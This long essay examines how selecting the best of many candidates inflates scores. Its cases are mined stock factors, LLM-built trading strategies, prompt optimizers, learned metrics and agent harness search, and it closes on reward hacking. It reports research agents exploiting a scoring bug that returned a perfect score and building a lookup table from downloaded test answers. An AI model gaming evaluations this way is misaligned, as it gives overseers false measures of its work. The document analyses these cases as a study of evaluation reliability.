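Published factors usually come with an economic reason, which might protect against overfitting. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) tested this in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* by comparing about 200 published factors with ones they mined by brute force. They combined 242 quantities, nearly all from company accounts, into 29,315 ratios and scaled changes. They then compared each published factor with every mined factor that had a t-statistic above 2 or below −2 in the years the original study covered, roughly 6,000 for each published factor.

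After the original study periods, the published factors kept 53% of their return and the mined ones kept 51%. The brute-force search also found some factors before anyone had published them. When it used only data from 1963 to 1980, its strongest results included company investment and share issuance, which became well-known factors decades later.

The researchers ran the same search on data that should contain no information. They built 3,160 portfolios from the letters in companies' ticker symbols, for example by buying stocks whose symbols begin with A and selling short those that begin with B. Some of these portfolios also reached a t-statistic of 2, but their later returns averaged about zero. The accounting search had almost ten times as many candidates, yet its results held up far better in later data. This is consistent with the formulas for luck over many trials, because the best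 result expected from luck alone grows slowly with the number of candidates, and real differences between candidates can easily outweigh it.

The 51% is more favorable than what a typical user of a search would get, for two reasons. It is an average over thousands of factors, whereas AutoMetrics, for example, keeps at most five metrics. Many of the portfolios also give every company equal weight, so they depend heavily on small companies. Chen and colleagues also sorted the mined factors by their returns over the previous 30 years. An investor could profit from the group with the most negative returns by reversing the trades. That group's return shrank by 17% in the following year when companies were weighted equally, and by 57% when they were weighted by size.

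### Shrinkage, and what it can't foresee

Chen and Dim (2023) ask in *High-Throughput Asset Pricing* whether an investor could have known in advance which mined factors to trust. They built about 136,000 strategies from accounting ratios, past returns and ticker symbols. Each source had equal-weighted and size-weighted versions, making six families.

They correct for luck with empirical Bayes, a form of shrinkage. Like the James–Stein estimator, it uses the spread of the results to determine how far to pull each one, in this case towards zero. A family's scores shrink all the way to zero if they spread no wider than luck alone would produce, and change little if they spread much wider.

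In the simplest version, every strategy has a t with a noise variance of 1. If V is the variance of the t values within a family, then

$$\text{estimated true value} = \left(1-\frac{1}{V}\right) t$$

For a ticker family, V is close to 1, so even the best strategy gets an estimate near zero. In a family with V = 4, each strategy would keep three quarters of its score. The fraction kept is the same as σ²/(σ² + s²), the real share of the best score in the winner's curse formula for candidates that differ in quality. Chen and Dim used a more flexible model of each family's true values and re-estimated it every year from the previous 20 years of returns.

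Between 1983 and 2004, the model's estimates were very accurate. Of 120 groups of strategies, nearly all had later returns within two standard errors of the prediction. Some groups of ticker strategies had earned up to 4% a year on past data, and the model correctly predicted later returns near zero. The best group of size-weighted accounting strategies had earned around 9%, and the model predicted about 2%. For the most extreme equal-weighted accounting strategies, the model predicted that nearly all of the past return would continue, and the later return matched the prediction, at about 8% a year after reversing the trades.

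An investor who bought the top 1% of mined strategies each year would have earned 5.7% a year from 1983 to 2020, before allowing for the difficulty of trading small stocks, compared with 5.9% for published factors. The mined portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 1.46, and picking the top 1% on raw past Sharpe ratios, with no correction, gave 1.45. Chen and Dim prove that corrected and raw rankings choose the same strategies if all scores are equally noisy and the families that reach the cutoff have the same distribution of true values. In that case the correction lowers the predicted return but doesn't change which strategies are chosen.

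The model's predictions became less accurate after 2005. The top 1% portfolio earned 8.17% a year up to 2005 and 2.03% a year from then until 2020. Because the model relied on twenty years of old data that didn't reflect the change in the market, it still predicted returns of up to 9% a year for the extreme equal-weighted accounting groups. Their actual returns were much closer to zero.

### What strict corrections throw away

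The strict correction that Harvey and colleagues recommend limits the false discovery rate, which is the share of accepted factors that are worthless. For a given hurdle, an analyst can estimate this rate by dividing the share of worthless factors that would pass by luck by the share of all factors that did pass. The strict method then multiplies the estimate by

$$1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1N$$

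as insurance against awkward patterns of correlation among the N tests. For 29,000 strategies the multiplier is about 10.9. To promise a false discovery rate of 1%, the investor must therefore find a hurdle at which the ordinary estimate is below 0.1%.

A hurdle that high removes many real factors along with the lucky ones. A real but modest factor with a short history often has a t between 2 and 3, the same range as a worthless factor that got lucky. Of the five groups of strategies in Chen and Dim's data that went on to earn at least 3% a year, the strict method accepted only one, while a milder method accepted four. The milder method replaces the multiplier with an estimate of the share of worthless factors, based on how many scores lie close to zero, and it allowed a false discovery rate of 10%.

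Jensen and colleagues measured the returns lost by using the strict method. The US factors that it rejected but their Bayesian model accepted earned a market-adjusted 0.35% a month on later data, with a t-statistic of 5.1. They also calculate that a factor with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs about 15 years of data to reach a t-statistic of 1.96, but about 31 years to reach a stricter threshold of 2.78.

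Strictness may still be right when a false discovery would do serious harm. Chen and Dim consider another cautious method, which accepted three of the five groups, natural when choosing a worthless strategy would be catastrophic. By the same reasoning, a developer might demand more evidence for a metric used to train a model than for one shown on a dashboard.

Estimates of how many published factors are false depend on assumptions about unpublished results. *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true* (2022) calculates an upper limit from published factors, whose average t value is about 5.1. If the absolute t values of all results, published or not, follow an exponential distribution, and those above 2 exceed it by 3.1 on average, then about 52% of all results exceeded 2. Worthless factors that pass this threshold by luck can make up at most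 5% of all results, so at most about 10% of the findings are false. With size-weighted portfolios, the average t value is about 3.4 and the limit rises to 20%.

The exponential assumption matters a lot because nobody can see the unpublished failures. Chen (2018), in *Do t-Statistic Hurdles Need to be Raised?*, argues that this is a bigger problem for setting a new hurdle, which requires guessing at the missing results, than for estimating how far to shrink the published ones. Chen and Zimmermann (2018), in *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, estimated that shrinkage for 156 published portfolios. Correcting for publication bias lowered returns by only 12%, and a t-statistic of 1.8 was enough to control for multiple testing.

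### Three causes of decline

If luck accounts for only 12% of the original returns, other causes must explain why later returns are about half as large. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, separate some of these causes by timing. They followed 97 factors from 80 studies. The average return was 0.582% a month during the original study period, 0.402% between the end of that period and publication (56 months on average), and 0.264% after publication.

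To compare each factor with its own past, they fit the regression

$$R_{it}=\alpha_i+\beta_1 S_{it}+\beta_2 P_{it}+e_{it}$$

R is the return of factor i in month t, and α is that factor's baseline. S is 1 in the months after the study period but before publication, P is 1 after publication, and each is 0 otherwise. The estimates are −0.150 for β₁ and −0.337 for β₂, which are declines equal to 26% and 58% of the original average return.

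If a factor looked good by luck, the luck should disappear as soon as the study period ends, before the paper is published. Selection of lucky factors can therefore explain at most the 26% fall. It may explain less, because some of the fall may come from traders who saw early drafts and started to use the factor.

Publication doesn't change how much luck contributed to the original result, so McLean and Pontiff attribute the remaining 32 percentage points of the decline to investors who trade on what they read. This is a lower limit, for the same reason. After publication, trading volume rose in the affected stocks, and short selling increased in those with low predicted returns. Returns also fell less for factors concentrated in stocks that are hard to trade.

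McLean and Pontiff's estimate of the publication effect holds after controlling for time trends, but later studies attribute more of the decline in returns to general changes in the market. When Chen and colleagues added an indicator for the years after 2004 to a similar regression, that period was associated with a fall equal to about 60% of the original return. For factors without a risk-based explanation, the separate drop after the study period shrank to nearly zero. The standard error of that estimate was 14.5 percentage points, so a selection effect of 26% remains possible.

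Chen and Dim also found lower returns after 2004 among thousands of mined strategies, most of which had probably never appeared in a journal. They think better information technology was the main cause. Company accounts once reached many investors by post, so anyone who processed them quickly had an advantage. But computers also helped traders find the same patterns for themselves, so the second and third causes are hard to separate.

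*Why and how systematic strategies decay* (Falck, Rej and Thesmar, 2021) puts more weight on selection. The researchers rebuilt 72 published factors and looked for features that predicted how much each one would decline. The year of publication explained 30% of the variation, with newer factors declining more, but that pattern fits all three causes. Signs of overfitting explained another 15%. Factors declined more if their formulas needed more operations, or if the original result depended heavily on a few stocks or a few observations. Measures of how easily other traders could trade on the same factor explained almost none of the remaining variation, and the original t-statistic predicted the decline only weakly.

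All three causes have some counterpart in AI evaluation, but only selection carries over directly. A program that picks metrics using a small set of ratings will pick some partly by luck, just as a journal or a bank does with factors. Developers who train their systems to score well on a known metric are the closest counterpart to other traders, although training changes the outputs being scored rather than a market price. General change has a counterpart too, because AI systems and their users change. A metric fitted to complaints about one chatbot may miss the typical mistakes of its successor.

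The relevant figures from finance are therefore the estimates that isolate selection, which are 12% and at most 26%, rather than the 58% decline. Those estimates come from factors found using 27 years of data on average, and a search over 80 ratings has much less data to work with.

### Language-model searches on later data

Searches by language models test the premise more directly, because they are automatic and researchers can record every attempt. The August 2026 study included several. In Gençay's search of 102 trials, the winner's Sharpe ratio fell from 1.69 to 0.18 on new data. In a search of 100 candidates with a different company's model, the winner's ratio fell from 0.44 to −0.33. In a third search, over 39 funds that hold stocks, bonds, commodities and currencies, it fell from 0.37 to −0.23.

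Gençay certifies a strategy only if the 95% confidence interval for its later Sharpe ratio lies above zero. No strategy found by a language model passed. Two passive benchmarks on the 39 funds did, so the test can be passed. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 had a ratio of 0.85, and an equal holding of all 39 funds had 0.71.

But a rejected strategy isn't necessarily worthless. Gençay repeated a smaller search five times, with 18 trials each, and every run produced the same type of winning strategy, one that trades on unusually large price moves. All five winners made money over the next four years, with Sharpe ratios between 0.59 and 0.70, but none passed, because a strategy with a true ratio of 0.6 needs about 11 years of later data to reach a t-statistic of 2. Holding the stocks in equal amounts had a ratio of 0.60 over the same four years, so it would have had no better chance of passing.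 The winners may have captured a real effect or benefited from the same rising market.

Zhang's *Hard to Fool* describes a research loop that makes it difficult for a language model to benefit from a lucky result. The model can only fill in a form with a fixed vocabulary, and separate code does the testing. A candidate must pass every check on the discovery data, including a profit after costs, a profit at higher costs and a minimum number of trades. At most three candidates advance to the validation period. The system writes a permanent record before it reads the final holdout, so a run that crashes after that still counts as the one permitted use.

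The options rule that fell from Sharpe ratios of 2.94 and 3.34 to 0.26 came from this loop. On the holdout it passed eight of nine checks and made a small profit, even at double the trading costs. Zhang rejected it because it failed the remaining check by losing money in one half of the period. A reader could call this a failure or a 90% decline to a small positive return, and 72 holdout trades are too few to show which description is better.

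Most of Zhang's other campaigns also found nothing. In one, four of 232 simple rules survived. They included both buying after a 20-day fall and buying after a 20-day rise, which suggests that all four had just benefited from a rising market. None of the rules that went on to validation passed.

Two results survived the checks set for them. One is that stocks with a large share of their trading away from public exchanges tend to do worse afterwards, which held in every year from 2021 to 2026. The other is that the stocks that fall most on days when the whole market crashes tend to recover. The second result came from a campaign designed to test the opposite idea, that sudden moves continue. Zhang presents both as research findings, not trading strategies.

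Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoAlphaBench*, tested nine models on a much larger scale. In each campaign, an agent worked through about a hundred tasks. For each task, it could normally run up to five backtests on development data before it had to submit one factor. Deng and colleagues scored the factors on a separate period of Chinese stock data, with portfolio results from January 2023 to September 2026. Agents chose any idea they liked in the "free" setting, chose within an assigned research area in the "guided" setting, and could read the earlier proposals first in the "cascaded" setting. The table averages the campaigns in each setting.

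| Setting | Campaigns | Mean development Sharpe ratio | Mean held-out Sharpe ratio | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 9 | 2.24 | 0.81 | 36% |
| Guided | 9 | 2.39 | 1.52 | 63% |
| Cascaded | 8 | 1.60 | 0.95 | 59% |

The held-out average was below the development average in all 26 campaigns but still positive in 24. The worst declines came from agents that kept returning to one idea. When Claude Opus 5.5 chose freely, three quarters of its proposals were about liquidity, and its average fell from 2.22 in development to −0.06 on held-out data. When it was assigned research areas, its average fell from 2.73 to 1.51.

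More search also helped in this benchmark. In a separate experiment, Deng and colleagues used development results to choose among the first k versions of each factor, then scored the choice on the held-out data. As k rose from 1 to 10, the average held-out score rose for all four models tested, for example from 19.7 to 26.4 for Opus 5.5. If the agents had only been fitting noise, the scores would have stayed flat. Because later versions revised earlier ones, the gain may come from better ideas as well as wider choice. One caveat is that the models may have learned about part of the held-out period during training, a possibility Deng and colleagues leave for separate tests.

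Qian, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Quant-Arena*, got worse results on the same country's market when they measured profits. Nine models, run at different levels of reasoning effort, designed 38 strategies with feedback from 2022 and 2023. Each strategy then traded once through 2024 in a simulation that included realistic costs. Only 13 made money, and only one beat the 17.1% return from holding all stocks in equal amounts, by 1.4 percentage points.

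Yet in 31 of the 38 runs, the models' stock rankings correlated positively with the next returns, so they contained some information about 2024. But for most models, the 75 top-ranked stocks, which the strategies bought, weren't the ones that rose most. The strategies also kept much of their money in cash during a rising market. Selection on past data was at most part of the problem. When Qian and colleagues compared models that revised their work after feedback with models that had a single attempt, feedback raised the score by 10.4 points on the research years and 5.7 on 2024, so about half of the gain carried over.

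### The version of the premise that holds up

Large collections of mined factors have kept around half of their returns on later data, and much of the decline has causes other than luck. The evidence therefore doesn't show that mined factors are generally worthless. There is good evidence, however, that the score that got a factor chosen is usually too high, by an amount that depends on the data the program searches. Factors built from ticker symbols lost everything, equal-weighted factors built from accounting ratios lost little before 2004, and those from the AutoAlphaBench agents lost about 40% to 60%.

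The stronger claim is most plausible when researchers pick a single winner from weak candidates using a short record, as in most of the individual failures in Gençay's and Zhang's work. Those cases look more like the typical use of a learned metric than the large collections do, because a developer keeps a few metrics and has few ratings.

With 80 ratings, the noise in a metric's Kendall's tau has a standard deviation of 0.076. By the shrinkage formula, if the candidate metrics' true taus have a standard deviation of 0.15, about 80% of the winner's lead over the average candidate is real. If they have a standard deviation of 0.04, only about 22% is. Judges that a language model writes for a specific task may be closer to the first case, because each one is at least meant to describe something good. A search through thousands of autoencoder features may be closer to the second, because most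 of the features have nothing to do with quality.

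## How much search inflates scores on AI evaluation sets

Those two standard deviations were only illustrations. The best measurements of inflation in AI evaluation come from a slightly different search, in which a program rewrites a language model's instructions, scores each version on a small set of examples and keeps the best. An LLM judge's prompt can be tuned the same way, and AutoMetrics does this for one of its judges.

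Hu and Tang (2026) studied such searches in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. In most of their experiments, a small Qwen model rewrote its own instructions. In each round, it received the current instructions and four examples it had got wrong, and wrote four new versions. The best version replaced the current instructions if it scored higher on the selection set. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving grade-school math problems (GSM8K). The fresh score for each task came from 600 examples that the search never used.

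### A model of one round

Hu and Tang write the measured gain of candidate k over the current instruction as

$$\hat\Delta_k = \Delta_k + c + \eta_k$$

Here Δ is the candidate's true gain and η is its own error. All candidates in the round share the error c, because the program compares each one with the current instruction on the same examples. If the current instruction scored too high on those examples by chance, every rewrite looks worse than it is. As in Pav's model of trading strategies, the shared error doesn't affect how the candidates rank.

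Let s be the standard deviation of the true gains and e the standard deviation of the candidates' own errors. (Earlier formulas used s for noise. Here it stands for real differences.) The measured gains within a round then have a standard deviation of σ = √(s² + e²), and a share h² = s²/σ² of their variance is real. Finally, κ is the expected highest draw, which earlier formulas called K(N), and is 1.03 for four candidates. The best candidate's measured gain is on average σκ above the round's average. Only a fraction h² of that lead is real, so the measured gain overstates the true one by

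$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa \;=\; \frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\;\kappa$$

On examples that the search has not used before, the shared error averages out to zero and adds nothing.

Suppose the true gains have a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, which is typical of the TREC runs, and each example contributes a variance of 0.1 to a candidate's own error. With 16 examples, e is 7.9 points and the overstatement is about 6 points. With 256 examples, e is 2.0 points and the overstatement is about half a point. Sixteen times as much data cuts the noise by a factor of four but the overstatement by a factor of eleven, because the choice of candidate now depends mostly on real differences.

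The formula describes the best candidate before the program decides whether to accept it. A program that accepts only measured improvements adds a second filter, which matters because most rewrites do harm. In Hu and Tang's test runs, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first round improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task. Suppose a rewrite actually lowers accuracy by e, one standard deviation of the noise. It passes only if noise raises its score by more than e, and when it passes, its measured gain is too high by about 1.5e on average.

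To check the model, Hu and Tang compared its predictions with the actual overstatement in the scores of the first rewrites that their loops accepted. With 16 examples, the average overstatement was 9.1 points and the model predicted 9.0. With 64 examples, the average was 3.2 points and the model predicted 3.8. The match is good only on average. On Banking77 with 16 examples, for instance, the overstatement was 12.9 points and the model predicted 7.0, although that comparison used only four rewrites.

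### What the loops reported and what they gained

Hu and Tang pre-registered the main experiment, writing down the design and hypotheses before the first run. Each loop ran for 20 rounds and used the same selection set throughout. The table shows averages over eight runs, in percentage points. The inflation figures are for the final instruction. The real gain is how much better that instruction scored than the starting one on the 600 fresh examples.

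| Model size and task | Inflation, 16 examples | Inflation, 64 examples | Inflation, 256 examples | Real gain, 16 examples | Real gain, 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7 billion parameters, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

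Inflation was 13 to 20 points with 16 examples and 1 to 5 points with 256. The drop was statistically significant in every setting except Banking77 (p = 0.058). On TREC, selecting with 16 examples also produced worse instructions than selecting with 256. On Banking77, there was almost no real improvement to find. With 16 examples, the reported improvement there still averaged 12.5 points, while accuracy on fresh examples fell slightly.

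A newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, had the same problem when it started from an instruction that was already good. With 16 examples, the reported gains from its loops were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the real changes were −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 examples, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the real gains were 4.6 and 2.0. A developer refining a decent judge prompt is probably in a similar position, because the prompt can no longer improve much but can still get a high score by luck.

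### Stricter acceptance rules

One possible remedy is to require more evidence before accepting a change, and Hu and Tang tested three such rules in the same experiment. The first accepted a rewrite only if it passed McNemar's test, a significance test that compares two systems on the same questions. The second, a Bayesian gate, shrank each measured gain using a pilot study's findings about typical rewrites. The third chose the best rewrite on half of the selection set and accepted it only if it also won on the other half.

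None of them beat the greedy rule, which accepts any measured improvement, over whole runs. With 16 examples, the Bayesian gate ended 2.1 points below greedy on fresh data and the split-half rule ended 1.6 points below, though neither pooled difference was statistically significant. McNemar's test reduced inflation. In the smaller model's TREC runs, inflation fell from 17.3 points to 5.9, but the real gain also fell, from 13.7 to 6.3, because with only 16 examples the test rejects nearly every change.

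This is surprising, because the Bayesian gate had beaten greedy by about 0.8 points per decision when Hu and Tang tested single decisions on fresh examples. They suggest that reusing a selection set makes the greedy rule stricter over time, because once a lucky instruction is in place, a new one has to beat its inflated score. The data are consistent with this, though the experiment didn't isolate the mechanism. Later acceptances overstated their gains by less than the fresh-data model predicted, and inflation built up more slowly as the runs went on. With 16 examples, it averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds, 11.8 in the next seven and 13.6 in the last ten, after subtracting the starting instruction's own inflation.

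Measuring the search's result without bias was easier than improving it. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and one from late in the search on 64 examples that the search had not used. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number a 16-example loop uses to score its candidates. Using these fresh examples removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still about as large as the average real gain in those runs, so a developer would need several hundred fresh examples to detect gains of a few points.

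### Two prompt optimizers

GEPA and MIPROv2 are widely available programs for tuning prompts, and AutoMetrics uses MIPROv2 for its tuned judge. GEPA uses a language model to analyze failures and write better instructions, then returns the version with the best validation score. MIPROv2 writes a fixed pool of instructions at the start and searches among them. Hu and Tang ran both with validation sets of 16 or 256 examples. The table shows the gain implied by the validation scores and the real gain on fresh examples, in percentage points.

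| Optimizer and task | Reported, 16 examples | Real, 16 examples | Reported, 256 examples | Real, 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

GEPA's small validation set greatly inflated its reported scores but didn't make its final instructions worse, probably because scoring each candidate on fewer examples let it search more. When Hu and Tang ran GEPA for longer, with the same evaluation budget for both set sizes, it built up 91 candidates with 16 examples and nine with 256. With the small set, it then overstated its TREC score by 26.5 points, but its real gain was still about the same with both sets. MIPROv2 had nearly the same pool of instructions with either set, so the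 larger set could help without narrowing the search, and on TREC the larger set doubled the real gain.

The formula predicted how GEPA's overstatement would change with the size of the validation set, but where the overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the predicted amount. GEPA uses validation scores to decide which candidates to build on, so luck affects which candidates exist as well as which one is selected. The same could happen in AutoMetrics, where human ratings also influence both.

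(These figures concern the scores that the optimizers use internally. GEPA's developers reported their own results on separate test sets.)

### Learned metrics on held-out ratings

Evidence from searches for metrics themselves is less direct. Ryan and colleagues tested AutoMetrics on five tasks by comparing its scores with held-out human ratings. They also tested MetaMetrics, an earlier method that uses decision trees to fit a fixed list of existing metrics to human ratings, and a single LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, given the original instructions for human raters. The table shows each method's Kendall's tau with the held-out ratings.

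| Task | Rated outputs | Single judge | MetaMetrics | AutoMetrics with GPT-4o-mini | AutoMetrics with Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot replies | 20,324 | 0.259 | 0.204 | 0.324 | 0.342 |
| Code completion | 5,204 | 0.069 | 0.025 | 0.160 | 0.145 |
| Sentence simplification | 360 | 0.272 | 0.127 | 0.321 | 0.316 |
| Product descriptions | 100 | 0.161 | −0.214 | 0.334 | 0.382 |
| Travel plans | 72 | 0.199 | −0.119 | −0.034 | 0.365 |

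On the three larger datasets, every learned combination correlated positively with the ratings, although MetaMetrics was barely above zero on code completion. All the failures were on the two datasets with 100 outputs or fewer. MetaMetrics had a correlation of −0.214 on product descriptions and −0.119 on travel plans. AutoMetrics performed well on product descriptions with both models. On travel plans it worked with Qwen3-32B, but with GPT-4o-mini it did worse than the single judge, which was not fitted to the ratings.

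MetaMetrics' negative correlation on product descriptions is probably close to what a worthless metric would get, and doesn't show that MetaMetrics learned the opposite of quality. After 57 descriptions had gone into training, at most 43 were left for testing. With 43 ratings, the standard error of tau is about 0.11 even if there are no ties, so −0.214 is about two standard errors below zero. The correlation for travel plans is only one standard error below zero. Ryan and colleagues give much narrower intervals for MetaMetrics, of ±0.01 and ±0.02, but those measure variation between repeated runs and leave out the variation due to which outputs ended up in the test set. The same caution applies to AutoMetrics' successes on these two tasks.

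These scores all come from fresh data, and the table doesn't include the metrics' correlations on the ratings used for fitting, so the inflation has to be inferred. Ryan and colleagues' tuning experiments used separate development ratings, which allow a rough comparison. With Qwen3-32B and only generated judges, the default for small tasks, tau on the development ratings was 0.503 for product descriptions and 0.433 for travel plans. If the final test used the same default, those correlations fell by 0.12 and 0.07. With the full set of metrics, the correlation fell by 0.05 for chatbot replies and 0.01 for code completion, and rose by 0.04 for sentence simplification. The winner's curse would cause larger drops on smaller datasets, but with so few ratings, drops of this size could also be chance.

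The simplest search in the study ran every suitable existing metric and kept the one with the highest correlation on validation ratings. For travel plans, there were 19 such metrics, and the selected one had a tau of 0.074 on the test ratings. AutoMetrics' generated judges seem to be a better pool to choose from, as Ryan and colleagues also concluded.

### Faulty scoring that looks like overfitting

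Scores can fall on new data for reasons other than a search picking lucky candidates. In Hambardzumyan and colleagues' study of research agents, a fixed data split and hidden scoring added 15 percentile points after 24 hours of search and almost 20 after 72. (Their text gives slightly smaller figures, 13.0 and 18.4.) Always picking the solution with the best test score would have added only about 4 more points.

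Besides lucky data splits, bugs in the scoring code sometimes inflated scores. In one contest, the goal was to predict which of two chatbot replies a person had preferred, or whether it was a tie. The agent's program stored the correct answers as words but set the scoring function to look for the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function found no matches, so it returned an error of 0.0, a perfect score, for any set of predictions. A search that relies on this score will keep the solution permanently, because no other solution can score better.

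In the terms used earlier, the bug is a measurement flaw, because new data scored by the same code would also give 0.0, while the lucky splits are noise. Both make a search look as if it has overfitted. Hambardzumyan and colleagues' fix addresses both at once, so we can't tell how many of the 15 to 20 points came from each.

Taking over the scoring didn't stop every shortcut. On a separate set of 20 research tasks, the agents beat the published record on 11, but a manual audit found that only six of those results were clean. On a finance question-answering task, an agent downloaded the original dataset and built a lookup table from the test answers, which gave it a perfect score, compared with the previous record of 0.78.

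Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) controlled the scoring from the start in *FML-bench*, a comparison of six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks. Each run had 100 steps, and the agents saw only validation scores. On a scale where 1 is the full range of the task's metric, the average gap between improvement on validation and on test data was 0.025 to 0.045, depending on the agent. This was modest but not negligible next to average test improvements of 0.13 to 0.19. Zou and colleagues measured only the size of each gap, not its direction, so the average includes cases where the test score was higher and can't be read as inflation.

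### Tuning an agent's harness on its own test

A harness is everything around a language model that turns it into an agent, including prompts, tools, memory and the code that decides what happens next. Several groups now use programs to improve harnesses. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* that earlier studies searched for a better harness using a benchmark's tests and then reported the result on the same benchmark.

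Wang and colleagues reran this kind of search on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and compared it with simpler ways to use the same computing budget. With the original harness, three language models solved an average of 67.6% of the tasks in a single attempt. The evolved harness raised this to 69.7%, a difference of about two tasks. When a task counted as solved if any of five attempts passed, the harness search reached 79.0%, while five independent attempts with the original harness reached 82.0%. Most of the apparent improvement in the harness therefore comes from making several attempts with access to the tests, which a user with a new task and no tests wouldn't have. When the search had no access to the tests, the evolved harness did slightly worse than the original. The evolved harnesses also generalized only to a limited degree on held-out tasks.

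The same method did much better on long games, where it beat repeated attempts with a fixed harness by 80% on one benchmark and 11% on another. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the games' large room for improvement and detailed feedback.

Harness search can also produce gains that carry over to new tasks. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) divided 120 travel-planning tasks into 48 for development and 72 for testing before they ran anything. The evolved harness raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score, which started at about 0.16, by 0.143 on the development tasks and 0.133 on the test tasks. A 9-billion-parameter model gained more on the test tasks (0.119) than on the development tasks (0.056).

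Tian and colleagues controlled for noise more carefully than most. They scored each harness as the average of four runs, which halved the standard deviation from 0.023 to about 0.012. They prove that run-to-run noise inflates the score of the best of K candidates by at most √(2 ln K) standard deviations on average. The smaller model's search tried 26 candidates, so the limit is 0.03, far below the gain of 0.143. After each accepted change, they also reran the new harness on the same tasks so that a lucky score didn't become the standard for the next round. They still needed the 72 unseen tasks, because rerunning the same 48 can't show whether a harness just happens to suit those tasks.

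### Why large test sets hide the effect

These results seem to conflict with the studies of ImageNet and Kaggle, in which years of reuse did little harm. Most of the conflict disappears once the size of the test set is taken into account. Suppose a number of candidates all have a true accuracy of 50%, and their errors are independent. The standard error of each measured accuracy is 0.5/√n, so by the earlier formula the best of N candidates should score about

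$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}}\;K(N)$$

too high. With 100 candidates and 100 test items, the standard error is 5 points and the winner gains about 13 points by luck. With 50,000 items the standard error is 0.22 points, and the winner gains about 0.6. The table gives the lucky gain in percentage points.

| Test items | 10 candidates | 100 candidates | 10,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.9 | 13 | 19 |
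| 256 | 4.9 | 7.9 | 12 |
| 5,000 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 50,000 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The number of items affects inflation far more than the number of candidates does. Luck inflates the best score less with 10,000 candidates on 50,000 items than with ten candidates on 256 items. The studies that found little harm, including Bertran, Roth and Wu's, mostly used sets in the lower half of the table.

Real searches inflate scores less than these figures because their candidates are neither independent nor equally good. A 20-round loop in Hu and Tang's experiment scored about 80 rewrites. If those had been independent and equally good, with accuracy near 50%, the best score would have been about 30 points too high on 16 examples and 8 points too high on 256. The measured inflation was 13 to 20 points on 16 examples and 1 to 5 points on 256. Rewrites of the same instruction lead to many of the same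 mistakes, and many were too bad to plausibly get the top score by luck.

Noisy scoring, by contrast, increases inflation. The formula accounts only for chance in which items are in the test set, and an agent that behaves differently each time or an inconsistent human rater adds more. Hu and Tang's tasks had clear correct answers, so a search for a metric that agrees with a few dozen subjective ratings could inflate scores more than their loops did with the same number of examples. However, AutoMetrics compares only about 30 metrics once, while Hu and Tang's loops reused the same examples for 20 rounds.

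Their runs with 64 examples are the closest match to the roughly 80 ratings that AutoMetrics needs, and scores in those runs were inflated by 5 to 12 points. That range is a reasonable first guess for a judge prompt tuned on so few ratings, if its score is the percentage of ratings it predicts correctly. Searching thousands of autoencoder features with the same ratings would probably inflate scores more, because there are more candidates and most have nothing to do with quality.

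## Whether a measure that holds on new data also holds when systems are optimised against it

A developer may test a learned metric on several hundred fresh ratings and find that it still agrees well with people, so its earlier agreement owed little to luck. Often the developer then uses the metric as a reward and trains the system to raise it. But all the ratings, old and fresh, are of outputs from before this training. Training replaces those outputs with others that the metric scores more highly, and nobody has rated the new ones. The lesson from finance applies to reward hacking only if a metric's failures on fresh data help to predict its failures in training.

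### How training leaves the tested range

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the problem as a difference between two distributions of outputs. The developer tests the measure on one, and training produces the other, so accurate predictions on the first guarantee little about the second.

A standard formula, which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, apply to robots, shows how far apart the two can be. If training maximizes the reward r minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀, the best possible result is

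$$\pi_\beta(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

Here y is an output and β sets the strength of the penalty. Outputs that score 10β higher than the rest become e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as common relative to them. If the starting model produces such outputs once in 10,000 tries, they make up about 69% of what the optimized model produces. A check on 1,000 fresh outputs from the starting model would miss them about nine times out of ten. A metric that gives them high scores by mistake can therefore pass the check and still ruin the model optimized against it.

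Real training can also produce behavior that the starting model would almost never show, so samples from that model cannot cover it. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that standard training may therefore miss the best result even with unlimited data.

### Overoptimized reward models

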